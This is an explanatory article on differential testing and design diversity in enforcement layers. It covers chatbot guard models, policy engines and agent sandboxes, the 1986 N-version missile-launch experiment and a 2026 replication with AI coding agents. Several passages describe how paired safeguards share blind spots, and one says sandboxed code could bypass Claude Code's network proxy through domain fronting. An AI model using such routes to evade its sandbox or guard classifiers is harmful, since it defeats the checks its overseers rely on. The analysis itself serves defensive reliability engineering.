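# Differential testing of guardrails, sandboxes and policy engines: how often independent implementations disagree, and whether diversity helps

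## What enforcement layers are and what comparing them shows

An enforcement layer is a component of a computer system that allows or blocks an input, a request or an action according to some rule. A spam filter is one, and so is the part of an operating system that stops one user from opening another user's files. A layer can err by allowing something it should block (a miss) or blocking something it should allow (a false block). Engineers can rarely prove that a layer makes neither error, so they often take a second layer that other people built for the same job and either compare the two during testing or run them side by side. Both practices rely on separately built layers making different mistakes. Researchers have measured how far this holds in software ranging from a missile-launch program of the 1980s to the chatbot filters of 2026.

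### Guard models, policy engines and sandboxes

A guard model is a machine-learning model that classifies text or a proposed action as safe or unsafe. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, takes the content to judge and a policy written as a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. The model computes how likely each answer is and converts the two likelihoods into a score, and the operator chooses the score at which blocking begins. Mistral argues in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) that no single set of harm categories is correct, because a text that is fine in a tool for security researchers may do harm on a mental-health platform.

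A policy engine is a program that evaluates written access rules and returns allow or deny. Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts one between AI agents and the tools they call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop's customer-service agent that can issue refunds. One rule permits a refund if the amount is below $500, and another forbids any refund on an order more than 90 days old. The engine denies every request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. The engine therefore allows a $200 refund on a week-old order, but denies the same refund on a 100-day-old order and any refund of exactly $500. Anyone who has the rules can work out the one right answer to each request.

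A sandbox limits what the code inside it can reach. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run its shell commands in one. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a command there can by default write only to the current working directory and its subfolders. Its network traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which restricts it to approved domains. Seatbelt enforces the restrictions on macOS, and bubblewrap enforces them on Linux. The two are natural candidates for comparison because they were built separately but enforce the same rules.

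Claude Code also has a guard model, a classifier that judges the agent's proposed actions in "auto mode." Anthropic made this the starting mode for new sessions on several paid plans from August 14, 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic warns that the classifier may let some risky actions through and occasionally block benign ones.

### Test inputs without answers

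Testing an enforcement layer requires inputs and the correct answer for each one. A program can generate millions of inputs, but correct answers are harder to get. Whatever supplies them is called the test's oracle, and *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys decades of attempts to find one. Even with an exact specification, someone still has to apply the rules to each generated request, and a program that does this is another policy engine.

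That other engine can itself serve as the oracle. Barr and colleagues credit the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who proposed that programs written to find an unknown answer be checked against a "pseudo-oracle", an independently produced version of the same program.

In differential testing, a tester gives the same inputs to several implementations of one specification and examines every difference in output. William McKeeman named the method in *Differential Testing for Software* (1998), after trying it on C compilers at Digital Equipment Corporation. His system generated a random C program, compiled it with several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared the results. If the compiler under test crashed or hung, or if the outputs differed, the system saved the case for a person to examine. Otherwise, it discarded the case.

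The inputs determine how deep such a test reaches. Random characters seldom got past a compiler's first stage, so McKeeman built his generator in seven levels, the last of which produces complete programs that run without violating the C standard and print their variables before they stop. A policy engine will likewise reject a random string as malformed before it applies any access rule.

### What a difference proves

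A discrepancy is an input on which two implementations give different decisions. If the specification is exact, a discrepancy proves that at least one implementation is wrong, and exactly one is wrong if the only possible decisions are allow and deny. The comparison doesn't show which one, so someone has to check the rules.

A disagreement between implementations is weaker proof of a bug when the specification is vague. Even the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can produce different results and both be correct. McKeeman dealt with part of this problem by rerunning each differing program with extra checks inside it and dropping the program if it broke the standard. He could do this because the C standard states where its requirements end, which policies on harmful text seldom do.

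The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models that makes use of that vagueness. The developers split their training data in half, trained a strict and a lenient classifier on one half, and had both label the other. They marked text as "controversial" where the two classifiers disagreed. Operators of the finished model can treat that class as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores better depends on the benchmark. The largest model's F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false blocks, was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, but 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat. Each benchmark reflects somebody's policy, so two guard models that disagree about a borderline text may each be correctly following a different policy.

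Two layers that agree may both be wrong, so agreement doesn't prove that either is correct. This problem is worse for allow/block decisions than for compilers. When two compilers are faulty, the programs they produce may print different wrong numbers, and a comparison will catch the error. An allow/block decision has only one wrong value for each input, so two layers that are both wrong about an input always agree.

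Suppose testers give 10,000 harmful inputs to two layers, A and B. Each layer misses 100, and 30 of those misses are common to both. Each therefore misses 70 inputs that the other catches, so comparing them exposes 140 inputs. The comparison does not reveal the 30 that both layers allow, and McKeeman's procedure would discard those along with the thousands of inputs that both handled correctly. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, so agreement between A and B is not a sound oracle. The testers can count the 30 only because they knew beforehand that every input was harmful.

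### Measuring shared failure

A coincident failure occurs when two or more implementations are wrong on the same input. The optimistic assumption is failure independence, which means that one implementation's failure on an input makes another's no more likely. Under independence, the two failure rates multiply. In the example, A and B each miss one harmful input in 100, so independence predicts that both would miss one in 10,000. That would be a single input, but they both miss 30. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, defines the dependency factor as the observed rate of coincident failure divided by the rate that independence predicts. In the example, it is 30.

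A more common measure is the phi correlation, which expresses how far two yes/no outcomes occur together. It is 0 for no association and 1 for identity. Write p1 and p2 for the two failure rates. Phi is then the excess of joint failures over the independent prediction, divided by √(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2)). For A and B that is (0.003 − 0.0001) / 0.0099, or about 0.29. Turned round, the definition gives the joint failure rate:

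P(both fail) = p1·p2 + phi·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to stacks of chatbot safeguards. In the example, the first term contributes the one joint miss that independence predicts, and the second term contributes the other 29. When failures are rare, the second term is much larger than the first even at a phi of 0.29, which would count as modest in most fields. A phi of 0.1 would still produce about 11 joint misses instead of 1.

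Correlated misses make a second layer less useful, but not useless. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it reduces misses whenever it blocks anything the first layer admits. If the system blocks whatever either A or B blocks, misses fall from 100 to 30, which is a real improvement but far less than the fall to 1 expected if the layers failed independently.

Phi can reach 1 only when the two failure rates are equal. If B misses 400 of the inputs, including all 100 that A misses, phi is only 0.49 even though B catches nothing that A lets through. The identity also assumes that both layers judge the same input, which is not true in a chain where one layer alters a message before the next receives it.

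Phi can also be negative. Bishop reports pairs of faults in reactor-protection programs where one program's failure always produced a 1 and the other's always a 0, so the two could never be wrong at once. The same would be true of two enforcement layers if one's only errors were false blocks and the other's only errors were misses.

These figures do not rest on an agreed definition of diversity. Kuncheva and Whitaker, in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, studied ten candidate statistics. Two of the simplest are disagreement, the share of inputs on which exactly one classifier is wrong, and double fault, the share on which both are wrong. For A and B, disagreement is 1.4% and double fault is 0.3%. Differential testing can observe only disagreement, while the pair's safety at run time depends on double fault.

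### Agreement beyond chance

Phi, as applied here, correlates failures, so it requires knowing the right answer for each input. Researchers who lack right answers often report how frequently two classifiers agree, but this raw figure is misleadingly high when most inputs are harmless. If the example also included 10,000 harmless inputs, and A and B each wrongly blocked 100 of them, with 30 in common, they would agree on 98.6% of these inputs. But two layers that each blocked 1% of inputs independently at random would agree on 98.02%, because both would allow nearly everything.

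Cohen's kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For A and B on the harmless inputs, kappa is (0.986 − 0.9802) / 0.0198, or 0.29.

Published comparisons show this gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety evaluation, an automated judge and the guard model WildGuard agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 items, but kappa was only 0.65. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compared WildGuard with Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 on a more balanced sample of 200 responses, of which WildGuard had labelled 135 as refusals and 65 as compliance. Raw agreement was lower, at 93.0%, but kappa was higher, at 0.84. The two measures can also rank the same classifiers in opposite orders. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a model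 trained to imitate other guard models agreed with Llama Guard 4 on 90.24% of items (kappa 0.753) and with Qwen3Guard on 86.84% (kappa 0.773).

Kappa, however, depends on the mix of inputs. Pooling the 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless inputs leaves agreement between A and B at 98.6%, but each layer now blocks exactly half of the inputs, so chance agreement is only 50% and kappa rises to 0.97. The layers haven't changed, and they still share 30 misses. A high kappa is therefore poor evidence either that two layers are safe together or that one of them is redundant.

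### Combination rules

Running several layers at once requires a combination rule, which turns their decisions into one. Changing the rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below adds a layer C that is as accurate as A and B, with any two layers sharing 30 errors of each kind and all three sharing 20.

| Rule | Misses per 10,000 harmful inputs | False blocks per 10,000 harmless inputs |
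|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 100 | 100 |
| Two layers, block if any blocks | 30 | 170 |
| Two layers, block only if both block | 170 | 30 |
| Three layers, block if any blocks | 20 | 230 |
| Three layers, majority vote | 50 | 50 |

Majority voting produces fewer misses and false blocks than a single layer, but it requires building a third layer. If failures were independent, it would leave about 3 errors of each kind, so correlation removes most of its potential benefit. "Block if any blocks" is the better rule against misses, but harmless inputs usually far outnumber harmful ones, so the two error rates rarely matter equally in practice. For a service that receives a million harmless requests, the two-layer version of this rule raises false blocks from 10,000 to 17,000. Correlation helps slightly here, since independent layers would wrongly block 19,900.

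Bishop makes a similar comparison for safety shutdown systems. Each program has a probability p of containing no faults, and the worst case is that faulty programs all fail alike. In that case, a majority vote among three programs is safe with probability p²(3−2p). A pair that shuts the plant down whenever its members disagree is unsafe only if both are faulty, which has probability (1−p)². At p = 0.9, the risk is 2.8% for the three programs and 1% for the pair. The pair is both cheaper and safer, provided that unnecessary shutdowns do little harm, which a shop can't assume if its agent keeps refusing legitimate refunds.

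### Three uses of diversity

Engineers who compare layers before release use the discrepancies to find bugs, but fixing those bugs removes the diversity that would make running the layers together useful. If they fixed all 140 discrepancies in the example, each layer's misses would drop from 100 to 30. Both layers would miss the same 30 inputs, so phi would rise to 1 and running B alongside A would catch nothing more on these inputs.

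Operators who let several layers vote or block jointly at run time rely on those layers rarely failing on the same input. The classic form is N-version programming, in which several programs written separately from one specification run together and vote on their outputs. Its appeal depends on the programs failing nearly independently, but a 1986 experiment found that separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would predict.

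Diversity can also be unplanned. Many systems contain two components, usually written by different teams, that must interpret the same message the same way, such as a filter that checks a request and a server that carries it out. Any difference between their interpretations could let a request get past the filter, even if each interpretation is defensible. The network proxy in Claude Code's sandbox is exposed to this kind of problem because it decides whether to allow a connection based on the host name the connecting program supplies, and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. Anthropic cautions that code in the sandbox could exploit this through "domain fronting", in which a program names an approved host on the outside of a connection and a different one in the encrypted request. The proxy then approves one destination, but the receiving server passes the request to another.

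## The 1986 experiment with 27 programs and why they failed together

N-version programming borrows an idea from hardware engineering. To protect against a circuit wearing out, a designer can install three and use the majority output, because worn parts seldom fail at the same time. Three copies of one program all contain the same mistakes, so voting can't catch them. In 1978, L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed that separate teams each write the program from the same specification and that the finished versions vote on the output.

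Using several versions is a cheap way to achieve very high reliability if they fail independently. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) gives the example of a safety system that responds correctly as long as any one of its three programs does. If each program fails independently on no more than one demand in 100, all three fail together on no more than one in a million. Engineers can demonstrate the first figure at modest cost, but demonstrating the second for a single program is very expensive.

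Avizienis also hoped to save on testing. He suggested that combining untested versions might "decrease cost while increasing reliability", as *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) quotes him. All this depended on what he called the method's "fundamental conjecture", that separate programming efforts would have a low probability of producing similar errors at the same point. John Knight, of the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, of the University of California, objected that nobody can test a "low probability" without a number. They tested for statistical independence instead, because it has an exact definition.

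### The experiment

The program in the experiment decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each input holds between 2 and 100 radar points, given as x and y coordinates, together with a set of parameters. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, who repeated the experiment with AI-written programs, divide the computation into four stages:

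1. The program evaluates 15 conditions, each a geometric test on some of the points.
2. It combines the conditions in pairs, using "and" or "or" or ignoring the pair as the parameters direct, and so fills a 15-by-15 table with true and false values.
3. It reduces the table to 15 values, one per column.
4. It launches only if all 15 are true.

The final output is a yes/no permission, like a policy engine's, but the experimenters also checked the 240 values leading up to it.

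Twenty-seven students each wrote the program in Pascal, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. All were graduate students or advanced undergraduates, and 21 had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. On average they spent 5.4 hours reading the specification, 15.7 hours designing and 26.6 hours debugging. Their programs ran from 327 to 1,004 lines.

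After a student had tested a program, it had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that several students shared. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, drawn from a distribution that engineers at Boeing considered realistic, and compared the results with those of a "gold" program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 values differed from the gold program's, or if it hit an error such as taking the square root of a negative number. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one such event occurred every ten minutes, a million would cover about twenty years of operation.

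### How often the programs failed together

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Twenty-three of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the million inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. The average failure rate was 0.07%.

If the 27 programs failed independently, with failure rates p1 to p27, the probability that none fails on a given input would be the product of all the terms (1 − p). The probability that exactly one fails would be the sum, over the programs, of that program's p times the (1 − p) terms of the other 26. Subtracting both probabilities from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the calculation, puts the expected number of such inputs at 127 in the million, whereas the experimenters counted 1,255.

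They expressed the gap as a z-statistic, the difference between the observed and expected counts measured in standard deviations. It was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level. The blog post points out that the normal approximation behind this statistic is poor for probabilities so close to zero, but the gap is so wide that any test would reject independence.

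The excess is greatest where many programs failed at once. The predictions in this table follow from the 27 published failure rates.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs observed | Inputs predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15,206 | about 18,700 |
| Two | 551 | about 126 |
| Three | 343 | about 0.5 |
| Four or more | 361 | about 0.001 |

Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail. For some pairs of programs, the failures overlapped completely. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. Version 7 failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14 both failed on all of those too.

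No input defeated more than eight of the 27 programs, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right on all one million tests. Comparing all 27 outputs would also have exposed every failure. But few projects can pay for 27 versions, so shared failures matter most in smaller systems, where two programs that fail together may form a majority.

### The mistakes behind the failures

The experimenters traced the failures to 45 faults, meaning pieces of code that cause a failure. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The others were ordinary programming slips. One student wrote `y[i]` instead of `y[j]`, and the program still passed its acceptance test and failed on only 1,297 of the million inputs.

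The shared faults were subtler. In one case, the specification required programs to compare angles using a routine of limited precision, which treats nearly equal numbers as equal. Four students compared the cosines of the angles instead. This works in exact arithmetic, but cosines barely change for angles near zero. The cosines of 0 and 0.01 radians differ by only 0.00005, so the routine may treat those angles as equal. Although the four programs shared this fault, it mostly made them fail on different inputs. Each failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but more than one failed on the same input only eight times.

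A second shared fault did so more often. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of these programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined the faults systematically and found two causes of joint failure. In some cases programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which indicates that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the errors were apparently different, but the failures were still correlated because special inputs cause trouble at several points in the solution. Knight and Leveson say that this second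 result puzzled them at first, since the faults were sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. The same input triggered these faults by sending each program down a path where it computed something wrongly.

Maps of the failing inputs help explain this. Paul Ammann and Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, varied two coordinates of an input while holding the others fixed, and marked where a faulty program went wrong. The failures formed solid patches, and every point they tried inside a patch failed. The patches differed enormously in size. Coordinates ran from −40 to 40, and one patch showed up on a grid with steps of 0.2, while another appeared only with steps of a millionth. If two programs mishandle the same special case, even for different reasons, their patches can overlap and produce many joint failures.

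Bishop describes a third mechanism, error masking, which can make programs fail together even when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose an output is true if any one of several conditions is true. A program that gets one condition wrong will still give the right output whenever another condition is true, so the error shows only when all the others are false. Let P0 be the share of inputs on which that happens, and suppose two programs contain unrelated internal errors, each occurring at rate q. Each program then visibly fails at rate q·P0. Both fail at rate q²·P0, because the same inputs expose both errors. If the visible failures were independent, both would fail at rate q²·P0². The dependency factor, the ratio of the actual rate to the predicted one, is therefore 1/P0. If P0 is 1/50, joint failures are 50 times as common as predicted.

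The launch specification is full of such combinations, and Bishop estimates that masking in it could produce dependency factors of 10 to 100. He suggests that the experiment may be close to a worst case for masking. The observed excess was about tenfold, so the form of the specification may account for much of it. But access rules often have the same form. If any of a dozen rules can deny a request, a mistake in one of them shows only when the other eleven would allow the request.

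### The critics and the 1990 reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for several years. They based much of their criticism on their own experiment, in which UCLA teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Avizienis and Lyu thought this contradicted the 1986 result. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, because a vote compares outputs, and very different faults can make outputs wrong on the same input. The UCLA group had published no failure rates, so nobody could tell whether its programs failed independently. A NASA-led team that included Kelly tested for independence with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected it.

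The critics also blamed casual methods and poor programs. Knight and Leveson answered that they had let participants choose their own methods, which didn't mean that participants used none, and that their average failure rate of 0.0007 compared well with the 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment. They conceded that this comparison may be unfair, because the UCLA inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. Their defense of using students was weaker. They noted that the critics' own experiments had used students too, but otherwise only guessed that professionals' errors would be less random, and so perhaps more similar. They did mention one participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose program failed together with that of a student who had none.

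Joseph called an acceptance test of 200 cases unacceptable for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that it would be, but the students had already done their own testing, and the 200 cases served only to screen out programs unfit for the experiment. The evidence suggests that heavier testing would not have removed the shared faults. Leveson and Timothy Shimeall had found in a study of eight programs that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. In the UCLA experiment, the 82 faults found before acceptance included one identical pair, and the five that testing found afterwards included another. Bishop gives a clearer example from a German reactor-protection experiment, where acceptance testing cut the total number of faults from 104 to 18, but faults that came from the specification fell only from 12 to 10. Testers are liable to misread a specification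 in the same places as programmers.

Another complaint was that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. The launch specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 for the UCLA one. Knight and Leveson said theirs was short because they had deliberately left out advice on how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which in their view made the six designs practically identical. They also rejected the charge that their programmers were poorly isolated, because some worked 3,000 miles apart without knowing one another, and all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. They saw no reason why it should matter that UCLA had paid its students and given them two weeks longer.

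Joseph's remaining objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failed whenever two of its programs failed, even if the two gave different wrong answers. Joseph argued that such a system produces no majority, and therefore no wrong output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when it should has failed, and that otherwise anyone could make a program perfectly reliable by having it stop every time. They also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 values and got identical results. Joseph has a point for many safety systems, where disagreement can trigger a safe default such as a shutdown or a refusal. But when two allow/block layers are both wrong, they always agree, so there is no disagreement to trigger the default.

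The strongest remaining objection is that the experiment tested only one problem, a limit the experimenters acknowledged. For that problem, they rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently, and they advised against relying on that assumption for critical systems until there was more evidence. Their figures show that N-version programming does improve reliability, and they did not claim otherwise.

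### Three average programs or one good one

Across all possible sets of three programs, majority voting had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about one-eighteenth of a single program's 0.0007. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. Correlated failures therefore removed most of the expected improvement, but the remaining improvement was still large.

In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) asked whether a developer would do better to spend the money for several versions on one. Airbus had used diverse software in its flight controls, while Boeing had decided against diverse application software for the 777. Hatton concluded from data on existing systems that diverse channels are significantly more reliable than the best single version the state of the art could produce, and worth the cost in the long run where failure is expensive.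 Based on the 1986 figures, a developer would have to make a single version about 18 times more reliable than average to match the reliability of diverse channels.

That factor varies widely. In the NASA experiment, the raw failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply (0.006 for one program and 0.0002 for three) imply a thirtyfold gain, but Bishop cites a statistically unbiased estimate of only four. He gives 13 for a later flight-control experiment whose programs shared fewer faults. He also reports that 60% to 80% of the NASA triples masked every failure, depending on the operating mode, while 10% cut failures by a fifth or less. Someone buying three versions doesn't know beforehand which kind of triple they will get.

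Researchers remained divided on Hatton's question. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that diverse software is more reliable than a single version "on average". *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) takes the other side, citing a 2001 article in which Lui Sha assumed a fixed budget of time and money and found that one carefully made implementation almost always beats three that vote. Knight and Leveson complained in 1990 that hardly any experiment had compared the alternatives directly. The budget argument is weaker where a second implementation already exists, as it does for most kinds of enforcement layer. Adding one then takes computing time and causes extra false blocks, but it doesn't require a second development project.

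### Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty

The students worked in isolation, but their programs still failed together. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically why this should be expected. Salako and Strigini set out Eckhardt and Lee's argument in modern notation.

Writing a program can be modelled as drawing one at random from all the programs a team might have produced. Each possible program either fails or succeeds on a given input x. The difficulty of x, written θ(x), is the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on it. For example, if a tenth of the programs drawn would fail on x, then θ(x) = 0.1.

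Now draw an input at random too. The probability that a single program fails is the average difficulty, E[θ]. For two programs by isolated teams, the chance that both fail on a particular input x is θ(x)·θ(x), because neither team's work affects the other's. Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the rate at which programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

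Suppose that 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0. A single program fails at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two programs both fail at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. If their failures were independent, the rate would be 0.001² = 0.000001. The pair is therefore ten times better than one program but a hundred times worse than independence would predict. If the first program fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, where the second program fails one time in ten instead of one time in a thousand. Each further program divides the rate of joint failure by ten, while under independence it would divide it by a thousand. The phi correlation in this example is only about 0.1.

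How much a second program helps depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In every row of the next table, a single program fails at a rate of 0.001.

| Difficulty of the inputs | Two programs, both fail | Three programs, majority fails |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.001 on every input | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
| θ = 1 on 0.1% of inputs | 0.001 | 0.001 |

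In the last row, every programmer makes the same mistakes, so extra versions don't help. Testing a single program measures only the average, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

### Littlewood and Miller's model of different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams draw from the same population of programs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller dropped that assumption in 1989. If team A uses one development method and team B another, each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

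E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the methods can fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the example, suppose method A has θ = 0.1 on 1% of the inputs and method B has θ = 0.1 on a different 1%. Each program still fails at a rate of 0.001, but the two never fail together. Real methods will probably overlap somewhat. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, both programs fail together at a rate of 0.00001, which is a tenth of the rate for two programs written by the same method and ten times the rate for independent programs. The two programs fail together no more often than independent programs would only if the methods share at most 1% of their hard inputs.

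The result gives engineers a reason to require different algorithms or tools from each team instead of relying on the teams' isolation, but it doesn't show which differences will help. Brilliant and colleagues concluded from the launch programs that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures, and Bishop reports that experiments with different programming languages found little effect on shared faults. If a second method is much worse than the first, two programs built with the better method may fail together less often than a pair built with one method each.

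### What the two models leave out

Both models assume perfect isolation between the teams. Shared schooling or textbooks are compatible with this assumption because they make certain inputs hard for everybody, which θ already includes. Events during development can violate it. Salako and Strigini consider a project manager who answers one team's question by sending a clarification to all of them. If the clarification is right, every version becomes less likely to fail. If it is misleading, every version may acquire the same fault. They account for such common influences by adding a further covariance term, which can be positive or negative, to the failure rate on each input. Complete isolation is therefore not always best, since some communication may improve the individual programs enough to outweigh the loss of diversity. Boeing's stated reason for rejecting diverse application software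 on the 777 was that strict isolation would have hampered communication among its developers.

The failure rates in the models are also averages over programs that teams might have written. A particular pair may share no failures or all of them, as the extremes among the 27 programs show. Researchers need many versions of the same program to estimate θ because they can't estimate it from a specification. This is why the 1986 experiment was so unusual and why few projects could apply the formula to their own software. The models also record only whether a program fails, so they don't distinguish two matching wrong answers from two different ones.

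For enforcement layers, the most serious omission in both models is that an attacker chooses the inputs. The models draw inputs from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for radar echoes. In the worked example, an attacker who sends only inputs from the hard 1% will defeat a single layer with probability 0.1 and a pair with probability 0.01, each a hundred times the average rate. The two layers fail independently on those inputs, since 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. The same two layers would therefore show no correlation in a test that used only hard inputs, but a dependency factor of 100 in a test on ordinary traffic.

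## The same experiment with AI coding agents

AI coding agents have made it easier to produce extra versions of a program. A coding agent is a language model running inside a tool, called a harness, that lets it create files, run code and fix its own errors. In a June 2026 study, Ron and colleagues gave such agents the 1986 launch specification word for word and repeated Knight and Leveson's procedure on the programs the agents wrote.

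### Forty-eight programs

The study used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), which between them ran 23 models. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations of agent, model and language. The agents also received 15 worked examples and the routine for comparing numbers with limited precision, but no advice on algorithms. The right answers came from a new reference program in Python, which the researchers checked with 82 unit tests.

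Forty-eight of the 69 programs passed the acceptance test of 200 random inputs. In 12 of the other 21 cases the agent never delivered the required program, in five the program crashed at once, and in only four did it give a wrong answer. *Reliability via N-version programming?* points out that the agents got no chance to repair a rejected program. The researchers then ran the 48 accepted programs on a million random inputs and counted failures the same way as in the 1986 experiment.

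| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, predicted by independence | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

The average agent did better than the average student, but three agents voting did worse than three students voting. Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of about 18, but the agents' by a factor of only three. The comparison is loose because the 1986 inputs followed a distribution that engineers considered realistic, while the new ones were uniformly random.

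The agents' 429 shared failures are 3.7 times the predicted 115.36, compared with a tenfold excess in 1986. One very poor program distorts the agents' ratio by raising the prediction. It failed on 10,469 inputs, while every other program failed on fewer than 1,000, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the 115 predicted shared failures. Without it, the prediction under independence would be only about 31.

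Programs often failed on the same inputs even when they were written in different languages or by agents from different vendors. Phi is defined only for pairs in which both programs failed at least once. Among such pairs from different agents, 87 of 158 had a phi of exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages. Each language taken alone had 419 shared failures. The only visible difference between vendors was that none of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed, while every other agent produced at least one that did.

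### The wrong circle

Most of the failing programs went wrong on the same two of the 15 launch conditions. Both require checking whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

A triangle's circumcircle is also the smallest circle that contains it, unless the triangle has an obtuse angle. In that case, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has radius 13. A program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that these points do not fit in a circle of radius 6.

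Two other conditions compare the angle at a point with a threshold near 180 degrees, but the specification doesn't say whether to measure the inside or the outside angle. In exact arithmetic the choice makes no difference, since an inside angle below 180 − ε is an outside angle above 180 + ε. But the comparison routine's tolerance grows with the size of the numbers, so the two methods can give different answers near the threshold. The same routine had also caused errors for the four students who compared cosines. The reference program measured the inside angle, and programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the outside one. The researchers counted the resulting differences as failures, but strictly the differences show only that the programs followed different interpretations of an unclear specification.

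Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification. That is fair for the angles but less convincing for the circles, because whether three points fit in a circle has one right answer, and 27 programs found it every time. The circumcircle case looks more like what Eckhardt and Lee meant by a difficult input, one where any programmer is likely to make a mistake.

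### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues evaluated all 17,296 possible sets of three programs. The mean number of failures per million fell from 387.44 for one program to 130.99 for a majority of three, and 11,844 sets never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with agents is useful.

Both averages need a closer look. The single worst program accounts for 56% of all the failures behind the first. The second can be reconstructed from the published counts. Suppose that 18 programs share one fault, presumably the circle fault, and that all of them fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote goes wrong on those inputs whenever at least two of its three members have the fault. The number of such sets is

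C(18,2)·30 + C(18,3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406

and the average over all sets is 5,406 · 419 / 17,296, or about 131. If two further programs share 10 other inputs, as the total of 429 suggests, they spoil another 46 sets. That leaves 17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844 sets with no failures, exactly the published number. This is an inference, not a result that Ron and colleagues report, but it is hard to see what else would fit both figures so closely.

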